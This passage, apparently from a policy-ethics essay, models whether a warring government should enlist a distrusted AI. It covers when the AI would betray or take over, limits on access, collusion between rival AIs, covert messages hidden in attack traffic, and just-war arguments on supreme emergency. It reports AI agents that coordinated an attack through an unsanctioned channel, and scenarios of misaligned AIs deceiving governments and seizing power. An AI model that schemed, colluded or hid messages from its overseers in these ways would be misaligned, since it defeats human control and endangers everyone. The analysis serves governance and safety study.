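Suppose that, for the AI, *T* is 10, *R* is 4 and *P* is 1. It will cooperate if *w* is at least 6/9, or 0.67. Once the rival is beaten, the government needs the AI less and gives it less in return. If that lowers *R* to 2, the AI will cooperate only if *w* is at least 0.89.

The weight depends on both patience and the chance that the partnership will continue. If a perfectly patient AI saw a 20 percent chance each month that its developer would replace it, its weight would be 0.8. At these values, cooperating would be the AI's better option during the war but not after the victory. The government also has to meet the condition, because it may be tempted to delete the AI after taking its help.

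| Situation | Value of betrayal in the first month | Monthly value of cooperation | Monthly value after betrayal | Lowest weight at which the AI cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After the rival's defeat | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| After the defeat, with narrower access | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Betrayal removes the government's power to punish | 10 | 4 | 10 | No weight is high enough |

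The formula assumes that the government can still punish the AI by withholding cooperation. If betrayal takes that power away, the AI might get 10 every month instead of falling to 1. Cooperation would then never be worth more to it than betrayal, and the more it cared about the future, the more attractive betrayal would be. Salib and Goldstein reach a more hopeful answer partly because, in their model, a successful attacker gets a single payoff and the game ends. An AI that could run an economy without people would keep gaining after it won.

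### Terms to ask for

The adviser should ask for narrow tasks, because they limit what the AI could gain by betrayal. In the table, narrower access cuts that gain from 10 to 4, which brings the required weight after the victory back to 0.67. The agreement should list what the AI may do and require a new decision for anything else. These limits may also make the AI less useful against the rival, so the government has to recalculate whether the help is worth the risk.

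An end date prevents temporary access from becoming permanent because nobody cancels it. But if the AI knows which month is the last, it won't forfeit any future cooperation by betraying the government in that month. With the wartime figures, it would get 10 by betraying the government and 4 by cooperating. An AI that foresaw this might betray the government before the last month.

A reward given afterwards can reduce that temptation. The AI would need to expect at least another 6 for handing back its access, so if it saw only a 50% chance that the government would keep its promise, the reward would have to be worth at least 12. Trustees should hold the reward so that ministers can't decide to keep it once they have won. The trustees also have to check what the AI wants to do with it. One reader of Finnveden's notes worried that an AI might ask for something that sounded harmless, such as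 scientific simulations, and use it to prepare a takeover. No reward of this kind would deter an AI that expected betrayal to give it lasting control.

A government should not let any essential service depend on the AI alone, because it then couldn't punish a betrayal by ending the cooperation without losing that service. If it can't find a substitute, it should give the AI a smaller job.

Other states can witness the agreement. They could keep copies of the terms and the AI's records, hold the reward, and publicly object if the government tried to cheat. A government that made its promise in front of its allies would have more to lose by breaking it, so the AI might find the promise more credible. Witnesses would be most useful if they had armed forces and networks that the AI had never worked on, because they could then help the government if the AI betrayed it.

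Officials might learn more from the AI's objections to these terms than from its accepting them. An aligned AI could reasonably warn that the war would outlast the end date, but it should be willing to let people decide whether to extend the agreement.

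## When the rival also turns to an AI it distrusts

Any terms that the government agrees on with its AI could be out of date within weeks if the rival enlists an AI too. The rival may distrust its own system for the same reasons, but it will at least suspect that the government is considering an AI's help, and it won't want to be the only side without it. In *mutual enlistment*, both human rivals accept help from AI systems they distrust.

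In the favourable version of the running example, the AI's help cut the rival's chance of ending up in charge from 40 to 15 percent and raised the risk of AI rule from 2 to 4 percent. Suppose the rival has an equally useful AI. If only the rival uses its AI, its chance rises to 65 percent. If both sides use theirs, the advantages cancel and the rival's chance returns to 40 percent, but the risk of AI rule reaches 6 percent if each AI used adds 2 points. The table gives the government's expected loss, still counting AI rule as 5 times as bad as rule by the rival.

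| | The rival refuses | The rival enlists its AI |
|---|---|---|
| The government refuses | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| The government enlists its AI | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Enlisting the AI cuts the government's loss by 0.15, whatever the rival does. If the rival is in the same position, the two face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both enlist an AI and end up worse off than if neither had.

It would not be one if the AIs were more dangerous. Suppose each enlistment added 8 points to the takeover risk, as in the less favourable version of the example. If the rival had already enlisted, the government would lose 1.15 by refusing and 1.30 by enlisting, so it should still refuse.

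### A model of two states that can race or pause

Roussel and colleagues' model of a superintelligence race also shows when a state should hold back even though its rival might not. Applying the model here means treating racing as enlisting the distrusted AI and pausing as refusing its help. The paper doesn't draw this analogy, and it fits badly in one important respect.

As before, a safe win is worth 1, and both states lose *C* if the winner loses control of the AI. A safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The safety level *s* is the chance that the winner keeps control, which is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for one that raced. σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. The lower it is, the more a small lead or a sprint improves a state's odds of winning. When σ is 0.1, a state that races wins 82 percent of the time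 against an equally capable state that pauses.

For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

and the best reply to racing if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

where *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, or 1.5 with these values. The formulas give the following limits. (Adding 1 to those in the first row gives the earlier ratios of about 2.6 and 9.9.)

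| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Lowest *C* at which to answer a pause with a pause | Lowest *C* at which to answer racing with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Between the two limits, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. The running example falls in this range. If AI rule is 5 times as bad as total defeat, *C* is 4. Each state then gets 0.50 if both pause and −0.18 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.20 and the other gets −0.31. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 31 percent likely to pause. Officials could therefore be right to pause even if they think the rival will probably race.

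Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four regions, which they call "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** losing control would be so costly that both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This region is largest when the states are almost equal.
- **Trust:** mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and both states prefer the pause.
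- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses, but the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The government in the running example is the weaker state, so Subversion should worry it most. Suppose the rival would win 88 percent of the time if both sides paused. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas predict Subversion when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. If *C* is 2, for example, the rival would hold back and the government would gamble. When *C* is above 3.6, even the government should hold back if the rival does.

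### When both AIs can take over

The paper lists several limits of the model. Each state decides once, the two states agree on how bad losing control would be, and each acts as a single person would, with no elections or disputes between ministries. The race also ends as soon as one state wins, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The analogy with enlistment fails here, because the losing side's AI would still have its passwords and might take over too.

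The assumption matters a great deal. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is about 12 percent if one state races alone and 15 percent if both do. When one state races, the other removes less than 3 points of risk by pausing, so *C* has to reach 8.86 before pausing is worthwhile.

Suppose instead that each enlisted AI has a separate 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever side wins. The total risk is then 15 percent with one AI and about 28 percent with two. If the odds of winning stay the same, refusing is the best reply to a rival that enlists an AI once *C* reaches about 1.6. For two evenly matched enemies, the case for refusing unilaterally is therefore far stronger than it is under the paper's figures. The case is weaker if the government's AI could stop the rival's from taking over.

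*The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says only that pausing can be in a state's interest under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

### Whether the race is a dilemma or a problem of trust

The usual argument for racing to build AI is that a worse country will build it if a better one doesn't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

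Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, worked out when that is true. The country that arrives first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. A country that doesn't accelerate while the other does comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

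(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *c* is larger than that, the game becomes a coordination game, in which mutual caution is also stable. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 2.4, so the game is a dilemma when *c* is 1, but cooperation is possible when *c* is 4.

In this model, one country's acceleration already brings the whole cost, so a second country adds no danger by accelerating too and always does better if it does, even if *c* is enormous. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one would. That assumption seems more natural for mutual enlistment. Root (2026), in another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, allows existential and systemic risks to accumulate and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

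The RAND report also considers countries that choose between caution and acceleration in every round until someone succeeds. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Cooperation is easier to sustain if caution brings reasonable benefits in the meantime and success in any one round is unlikely. Two enemies in a long stalemate might keep their AIs out of the fighting for this reason. A government that expects to lose its capital next month has less reason to hold back, because it expects few future rounds.

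In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This threshold is lower than the 31 percent in the previous model because a race is so much worse than mutual restraint.

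Their own example shows how easily the trust can be missing. The United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A state that regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad will build. If loss of control counted 5 times as much as Chinese domination, and China were certain to control its own system, building would have an expected loss of 0.50 and holding back only 0.20. The choice depends on how much worse, if at all, leaders consider human extinction than the end of their own state.

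States can build trust by checking on each other. Katzke and Futerman think states could do this fairly well for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. Inspections work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology is separate enough from the rest of the armed forces that checking it wouldn't expose other secrets. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because it doesn't meet these conditions.

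A promise not to enlist a distrusted AI would be very hard to verify. The AI already exists, and a general can give it access to military networks without building anything that a satellite could photograph. To prove that it had kept the promise, a government would have to let its enemy inspect those networks. Two enemies could more easily monitor a narrower promise, such as keeping AI out of missile launch centres that inspectors could visit.

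Better intelligence about the rival's AI could make a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Suppose there are two teams, skill matters about as much as risk-taking, and each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows how capable either team is, but rises to 67 percent if both know, because a team that knows it has a close competitor cuts more corners.

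Reducing the teams' hostility greatly lowers the risk. If each team considers the other's victory only half as bad as a disaster, and they know nothing about capabilities, neither has any reason to skimp on safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk. Five hostile teams with no information have an 80 percent chance of disaster, so a war in which several allies each enlisted an AI might be more dangerous than one with only two teams. Armstrong and colleagues are describing knowledge of the other side's strength, and evidence that it is keeping an agreement can still reassure. Inspectors should therefore check whether the rival has enlisted its AI, while revealing as little as possible about what that AI can do.

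### Whether the two AIs would stay enemies

All these models treat the AI as a hazard that makes no choices. But if both sides enlist misaligned AIs, each AI would have access to one side's armed forces, and the two might do better by cooperating with each other than by serving their governments.

One argument for expecting the two AIs to cooperate is that they could exchange proposals with each other thousands of times faster than either could with a human cabinet. They might also be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, which would solve the commitment problem that breaks up human alliances. Colonial powers that hated each other sometimes still bargained without consulting the people whose land they wanted. A local leader who tried to play them off against each other was at a disadvantage because they met with each other far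 more often than with the leader.

The colonial record is mixed, though, because European empires also often fought each other, and some indigenous nations did much better than others by choosing the right ally. Two AIs with different goals might likewise distrust each other as much as they distrust people. Engineers can also make collusion harder by giving an AI one small task at a time and no memory of earlier ones, but an AI that directs a war would probably need more memory than that.

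Suppose each AI has a 5 percent chance of taking over alone, but together they have a 30 percent chance and would split the gains equally. Each could then expect 15 percent of total control from the alliance, three times what it could expect alone. A government that wanted one AI to betray the other would have to offer more than that, unless the AI was content with less. But the AIs would also face a trust dilemma, because each would have to rely on the other not to confess. The governments could make this worse by rewarding only the first AI to report.

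If the AIs did cooperate, adding the takeover risks would understate the danger. If collusion doubled the risk in the first table from 6 to 12 percent, the expected loss from mutual enlistment would rise from 0.70 to 1.00. The AIs could also make their own warnings come true. If each told its government that the other side was about to attack, both governments would mobilise, and each would see the other's mobilisation as independent confirmation of the warning.

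The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that humans and AIs would be on opposite sides. He expects AIs to conflict with one another, with humans split between the camps, as human groups are now. On this view, agents with different values can live together under law, and wars break out because the institutions that keep the peace fail. Others reply that if an AI escaped from its developer and joined a hostile state, the problem would still be that the developer had failed to align it. The AIs that stayed behind might also be misaligned and care little which side won.

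In Barnett's picture, as in the running example, each camp contains both humans and AIs. This is only mildly reassuring for a government, because an AI might take its side against the rival and still intend to rule afterwards. His point about institutions is more useful, but two enemies at war share very few institutions.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines the bargain between the AIs in detail. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and would rather share the future than risk a war. They design a joint successor, which the two governments believe will enforce a peace treaty. The successor actually serves the two AIs and later kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the American system is aligned, and the misaligned Chinese one betrays its own government in return for a share of resources in space.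 The scenario shows how a deal could work, but it is not evidence that one would happen.

The best evidence about collusion comes from the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test they were taking would be scored.

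The case shows that many AI agents can find a way to communicate that their developer didn't intend and use it to coordinate something harmful. But the agents all came from OpenAI and were in the same evaluation, so they had similar training and much the same reason to cooperate. Two systems from hostile countries might have neither the similar training nor the shared reason. About 500 agents also stayed out of the attack, so even agents from the same developer didn't all act alike.

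If the rival's AI attacks the government's networks and the government's AI defends them, the two could exchange messages without setting up a secret channel, because each constantly reads what the other leaves behind. A message hidden in an attack would look like part of the attack. The government could have people, or a simpler program, examine a sample of this traffic, but they might not recognise a message hidden by a more capable system.

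### An alliance of the human rivals against the AI

If the AIs became more threatening than either human side, Walt's theory would predict that the two governments would instead ally against the AIs. They could do so without liking each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union were allies in 1942 despite their mutual dislike.

The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. Such talks don't oblige either country to limit its AI, and they fall far short of an alliance, since each government still treats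 the other as its main competitor.

An incident channel could still be valuable in the running example. If the government's AI attacked the rival's power stations without permission, the rival would blame the government. A phone call denying that the government ordered the attack might prevent retaliation, but the rival would know that a guilty government would make the same call. The government could support its denial by switching off the system responsible and handing over the records of what it did. Officials should decide before a crisis which records they could safely share.

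### Threatening to sabotage the other side's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain rivals who don't trust each other enough to make a treaty. They argue that a state bidding for sole control of superintelligence should expect other states to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to attacks on the project's data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its project.

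Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt that the parallel with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project can advance gradually inside buildings also used for ordinary work, so nobody may know when it has crossed the line. Sabotage might only delay the project, or might start the war it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman count the same threat among the reasons not to race, because a state might gamble that it could carry out a limited strike on another's data centres without escalation. Rendall and colleagues point out that covert sabotage could also lead a state to overestimate its chances in a confrontation, because it might not know that its systems were already compromised.

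The threat is even less suited to stopping a side from enlisting an AI once war has begun. The two sides are already attacking each other, so the threat of another attack deters less, and a side that expects to lose may ignore it. An AI that has copied itself elsewhere could survive the loss of a data centre. The threat might also lead the government to accept a higher grade of help, because the obvious way to protect the AI's machines from fast cyberattacks is to let the AI defend them.

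More modestly, the two sides could agree to tell each other if they found their AIs communicating. Both would gain from exposing a conspiracy against them, even during a war. But the rival would also gain if a false report frightened the government into switching off a useful AI. A warning should therefore include copies of the messages, which the government's staff could compare with network records that its AI had never been able to alter.

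## Whether a supreme emergency would justify it

Leaders who kept an AI running after such a warning would probably say they had no choice, because the alternative was the end of their country. Leaders have often defended terrible acts in war this way. Philosophers have tested this defence mainly on the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War.

### Walzer's exception

The American philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a *supreme emergency*, a phrase he took from Churchill. The danger must be close and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people. Even then, leaders may attack civilians only if they have no other way to fight and win.

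Walzer thinks Britain was in a supreme emergency from the summer of 1940, after France fell, until the summer of 1942. Bombers were its only means of hitting Germany, and they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so a large city was about the smallest thing they could aim at. Walzer describes the decision to bomb cities as betting a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory.

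In July 1942 Churchill said that Russian resistance and American help had opened other ways to win, but the bombing of cities continued until the spring of 1945. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer reckons that the great majority of these civilians died after the emergency had passed.

John Rawls accepted the exception in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), though he thought the emergency might have ended as early as the autumn of 1941, when the Soviet Union survived the first German assault. He treated Nazism as such a danger because it threatened civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy. Walzer was inclined to allow the exception even if only one nation faced enslavement or extermination, though "not without hesitation and worry".

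Walzer also insists that leaders who rightly use the exception still commit a crime. Bellamy (2004) reports in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that Walzer thought the British leadership was right not to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war. But a country can only disgrace its leaders in this way if it is still able to judge them. A government could announce in advance which ministers would answer for enlisting the AI, but after an AI takeover there might be nobody left to hold them to account.

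A minister might reply that the government doesn't need the exception, because enlisting an AI isn't an attack on civilians. Just war theory is more lenient about harm that leaders foresee but don't intend. But Walzer still requires leaders to reduce such harm, and to accept greater danger to their own soldiers to do so. By that standard, the government should use a weaker and safer AI system even if more of its soldiers would die. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths.

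### Lesser evils and rotten compromises

In *The Lesser Evil* (2004), Michael Ignatieff considered what democracies may do to fight terrorism. Like Walzer, he thought leaders might have to do something wrong to prevent something worse, and should admit that it is wrong. He proposed several tests for an emergency measure. It must respect human dignity, depart from existing law no more than necessary, and make people safer in the long run as well as immediately. Leaders must have tried milder measures first. Legislators and judges must be able to challenge the measure openly, and the government must respect its international obligations.

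A plan to enlist the AI would probably have most trouble meeting the tests of open challenge and long-run safety. The cabinet would want to keep the plan secret from the rival, so at best a few legislators might question it in private. Ignatieff was also writing about measures such as detention without trial, which a court can later end by releasing the prisoner, whereas an AI takeover might leave no court able to end it.

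In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), Avishai Margalit considers when leaders may make an agreement with an evil partner. He thinks they should never make a "rotten" compromise, which establishes or maintains an inhuman regime of cruelty and humiliation. His hardest test is Churchill's decision to side with Stalin against Hitler in 1941, when Stalin had already killed millions. Margalit thinks Churchill chose correctly, because Hitler's racism denied that all people share a common humanity and so attacked the foundation of morality itself, while Stalin's regime, though monstrous, did not. But he condemns the Allies' later agreement to send Soviet citizens home by force, which for many meant prison camps or death.

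Margalit distinguishes between an alliance and its terms, which implies that even if the government may enlist the AI, it may not agree to let it run prison camps or experiment on captured soldiers. His comparison of the two dictators is harder to apply, because Churchill could judge Stalin by years of rule and the government has never seen the AI rule anyone. Churchill also sent Stalin tanks and aircraft, which he could stop sending, whereas the government might give the AI access to its own defences.

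### Objections to the exception

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked in 2004 why only states should have the exception. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, quotes him asking whether rebels, huge corporations or even desperate individuals could claim it too. Coady thought each extension would make the exception less rare, and so less convincing, and he concluded that nobody should have it. Walzer later conceded that a non-state group might have a case if it faced genocide, but he didn't think any recent terrorists had.

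Primoratz agrees with Coady that a people without a state can also face extermination, but he would still deny the exception to companies and individuals. His answer seems better than a total ban, at least for deciding whose danger counts. The Jews of the Warsaw ghetto had no state, and their danger was as extreme as any in history.

Other critics object to the exception's logic. Christopher Toner argued in "Just War and the Supreme Emergency Exemption" (2005) that just war theory should reject the exception. Bellamy complains that Walzer calls civilians' right not to be attacked fundamental, then makes it depend on how much danger someone else is in.

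Daniel Statman objected in 2006 to one apparent solution, which treats the exception as a choice of the lesser evil. Benbaji discusses his argument in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*. Walzer noted that if the exception depended on the number of lives at stake, a nation of 50 million could kill far more civilians to save itself than a nation of 1 million could, and he very much doubted that large and small nations have different rights. He relied instead on the value of a community whose way of life passes from one generation to the next, though he admitted he wasn't sure he could explain why communities may do what individuals may not.

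Brian Orend holds that leaders in such an emergency do wrong but may deserve an excuse. He compares them to a terrified man who uses a bystander as a shield. Primoratz replies that cabinets usually discuss such decisions in committees and have time to weigh the alternatives, and that colleagues would remove a minister who behaved like a frightened animal. A government that spent several weeks negotiating terms with an AI would also have had that time, so it could hardly claim to have acted in panic.

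The most practical worry is that leaders will declare emergencies too easily. Bellamy points out that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have used Walzer's argument by claiming that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find that claim very plausible, but thinks the doctrine allows them to make it. Stephen Nathanson similarly points out that many Americans would have called the aftermath of the September 11 attacks a supreme emergency.

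Public demand for harsh measures is also a poor guide to whether they are justified. In a 1941 opinion poll cited by Walzer, about three quarters of people in barely bombed parts of northern England wanted reprisal raids on Germany, compared with 45 percent in heavily bombed central London.

In *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011), Lund defends Walzer's exception as narrow and consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought. Primoratz adds that people can misapply any moral rule, and tries to make this one harder to misuse. In his version, only the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land could justify deliberately killing civilians; the loss of political independence would not be enough.

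The narrower version is better for the government in the running example, because a mistaken claim of emergency could do permanent harm. The government's rival might make the same claim, a possibility that Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises for the doctrine in general. If both sides sincerely feared massacre, both could conclude they were entitled to enlist an AI. According to Coleman's *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015), Walzer limits the exception to victims of aggression. That limit helps only a little, since most countries at war believe they are the victim.

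### Whether the government's danger would qualify

The adviser should first ask what the rival would do after winning. A plan to exterminate the population would meet both Walzer's and Primoratz's standards, but a plan to take a province, impose reparations or replace the cabinet would meet neither. Annexation is harder to judge. Walzer calls the "survival and freedom" of political communities the highest values of international society, which might cover a country that lost its independence but kept its people. Primoratz thinks that isn't enough, so to meet his standard the government would have to show that the rival meant to kill, enslave or expel the population.

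The danger must also be imminent, and the evidence for that must not come from the AI. A government whose own scouts can see tanks 30 kilometres from the capital probably meets this condition, but one that expects to lose an arms race in five years doesn't.

The general might object that engineers need months to connect the AI to the army's networks, so a government that waits until tanks arrive will be too late. That is a good reason to prepare early, and engineers can test the system, build a cut-off switch and practise on an isolated network without giving the AI any new access. If the only useful preparation is to give the AI that access now, the general is asking for an exception before there is an emergency.

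Then the adviser has to ask whether the government has other means. In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that necessity had forced Germany to invade neutral Belgium. He admitted the invasion was wrong and promised to make amends. Walzer finds two claims in the speech: that Germany had to invade Belgium to avoid defeat, and that Germany had to avoid defeat. He thinks both were false. The invasion offered a quicker victory, but Germany had other ways to defend itself, and its survival was not at stake. Similarly, an official who calls the AI "necessary" in a memo may mean only that it would improve the odds.

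Sometimes leaders have no alternatives because of their own earlier choices. Bellamy argues that the Royal Air Force had favoured attacks on industrial and civilian centres for two decades before 1940. One of its officers, John Slessor, had proposed using aircraft to support the army and attack an enemy's supply lines and headquarters. Bellamy thinks Churchill would have had more options in 1940 if the air force had adopted Slessor's ideas. Likewise, a government that let its human analysts leave and never tested a weaker system may have only the AI left. The danger would still be real, but the officials responsible shouldn't get to claim that the lack of alternatives was unavoidable.

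Finally, the measure has to work. Bellamy notes that German production was more than three times as high in July 1944 as in February 1942, despite Allied bombing. Leaders can't know that an extreme measure will succeed, so the government needs better evidence than the AI's confidence in its plan.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Even if the danger met every condition, Walzer's exception would be a poor fit for enlisting a suspected-misaligned AI. The exception lets a community commit a terrible but limited crime to prevent an unlimited evil. A government that enlists such an AI risks an evil that may be unlimited to prevent a defeat that is usually limited. In a later essay that Primoratz quotes, Walzer describes the end of a community as the greatest loss we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself". By his own ranking, it isn't obvious that saving one community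 justifies putting all of them at risk.

The earlier calculation of expected losses counted only the country's own people. Suppose it has 10 million of them in a world of 8 billion, and that an AI takeover would reach everyone. In the favourable version of the example, accepting the help cuts the rival's chance of ruling by 25 percentage points and adds 2 points to the takeover risk, and AI rule is 5 times as bad as the rival's. Each citizen's expected loss falls by 0.25 units from the reduced danger from the rival and rises by 0.10 from the takeover risk, a net improvement of 0.15. Foreigners face the same added 0.10 with no offsetting benefit. Across the whole world, the takeover risk adds 800 million units of expected loss, which is 320 times the 2.5 million units that citizens gain from the reduced danger from the rival.

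The best reply is that the rival's victory might harm foreigners too. Churchill made this argument in 1939, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's coastal waters because Germany shipped Swedish iron ore through them in winter. He told the cabinet that a German victory would destroy the independence of every small country in Europe and that "small nations must not tie our hands".

Walzer agrees that a German victory would have done this, but he rejects the conclusion. Britain wasn't yet close to defeat, and mining the waters was useful but not necessary. More importantly, the Norwegians were entitled to decide for themselves whether the danger justified joining the war. Churchill expected Britain to gain more than it lost if Germany attacked Norway, but the Norwegians did not expect the same for themselves, and they refused repeated requests to let British troops through. Britain laid the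 mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded the next day, occupied the country and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war.

In the example, the reply succeeds only if the rival threatens more than 40 percent of humanity, or 3.2 billion people, assuming that the AI's help protects all of them as well as it protects the government's own citizens. This is because accepting adds 0.10 to everyone's expected loss but removes 0.25 from the expected loss of each person the rival would otherwise rule. A rival with a real prospect of ruling the world would meet this threshold, but a regional conqueror would not. In the less favourable version, in which accepting adds 8 points to the takeover risk, the reply fails even if the rival would conquer everyone.

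The reply is harder to defend if later generations count. Rule by a human rival may end before most of them are born, but rule by an AI might not. If officials count AI rule as 20 times as bad for that reason, accepting the AI's help fails the test against any rival, even in the favourable version. The reply is much stronger if the rival is about to enlist a more dangerous AI and the government's AI could stop it. Accepting might then lower the total risk of takeover, which would benefit neutral countries even if the rival's army did not threaten them.

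Even if the plan's expected benefits outweigh its harms, that doesn't mean the people it endangers have consented to it. Later generations can't consent, but neutral governments could at least hear the plan and object. Telling them would risk a leak to the rival, and an attack might leave no time to consult them. But a government with several months to decide could ask a few trusted neutrals, and one of them might offer help that made the AI unnecessary. Walzer allows leaders to override neutral rights in a true supreme emergency, but he says those rights remain in full force even then. The government would therefore owe the neutrals an explanation and whatever protection it could give them.

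### Who may decide

A faction may face as terrible a danger as any government, but that doesn't give it the authority to risk other people's lives. An elected government can at least claim to decide for its own citizens, who can question it in parliament or vote it out. A faction usually speaks for fewer people and is accountable to even fewer. A government therefore has a better claim to decide than a faction, but its claim is far from complete, because neither has authority over neutral countries.

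A faction's claim of emergency also deserves more suspicion, because the AI it wants to use against an enemy could help it rule its own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state with AI systems far more capable than those available then. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, and plotters who controlled autonomous weapons might not need even those. Forethought warns that a crisis would also weaken scrutiny, because armies that believe they face an existential threat might consider poorly vetted military AI the lesser evil.

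People who plot a coup may sincerely believe their justification for it. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the head of a national AI project fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes the project's AI systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the project head surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. Forethought adds that if the AI used in a coup is hiding its misalignment, the coup might succeed only until the AI takes power for itself.

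Though hypothetical, these scenarios should make people suspicious of governments too, because Forethought lists heads of state and military officials among those most likely to plot a coup. It recommends that no one person control enough military AI to stage one. A faction that says it needs the AI only to survive could therefore share control, for example by letting an allied government or opposition legislators switch the AI off. The faction could also limit the AI to what its defence requires. For example, villagers who fear a massacre might need drones to watch the road, but not the passwords to the police network in the capital.
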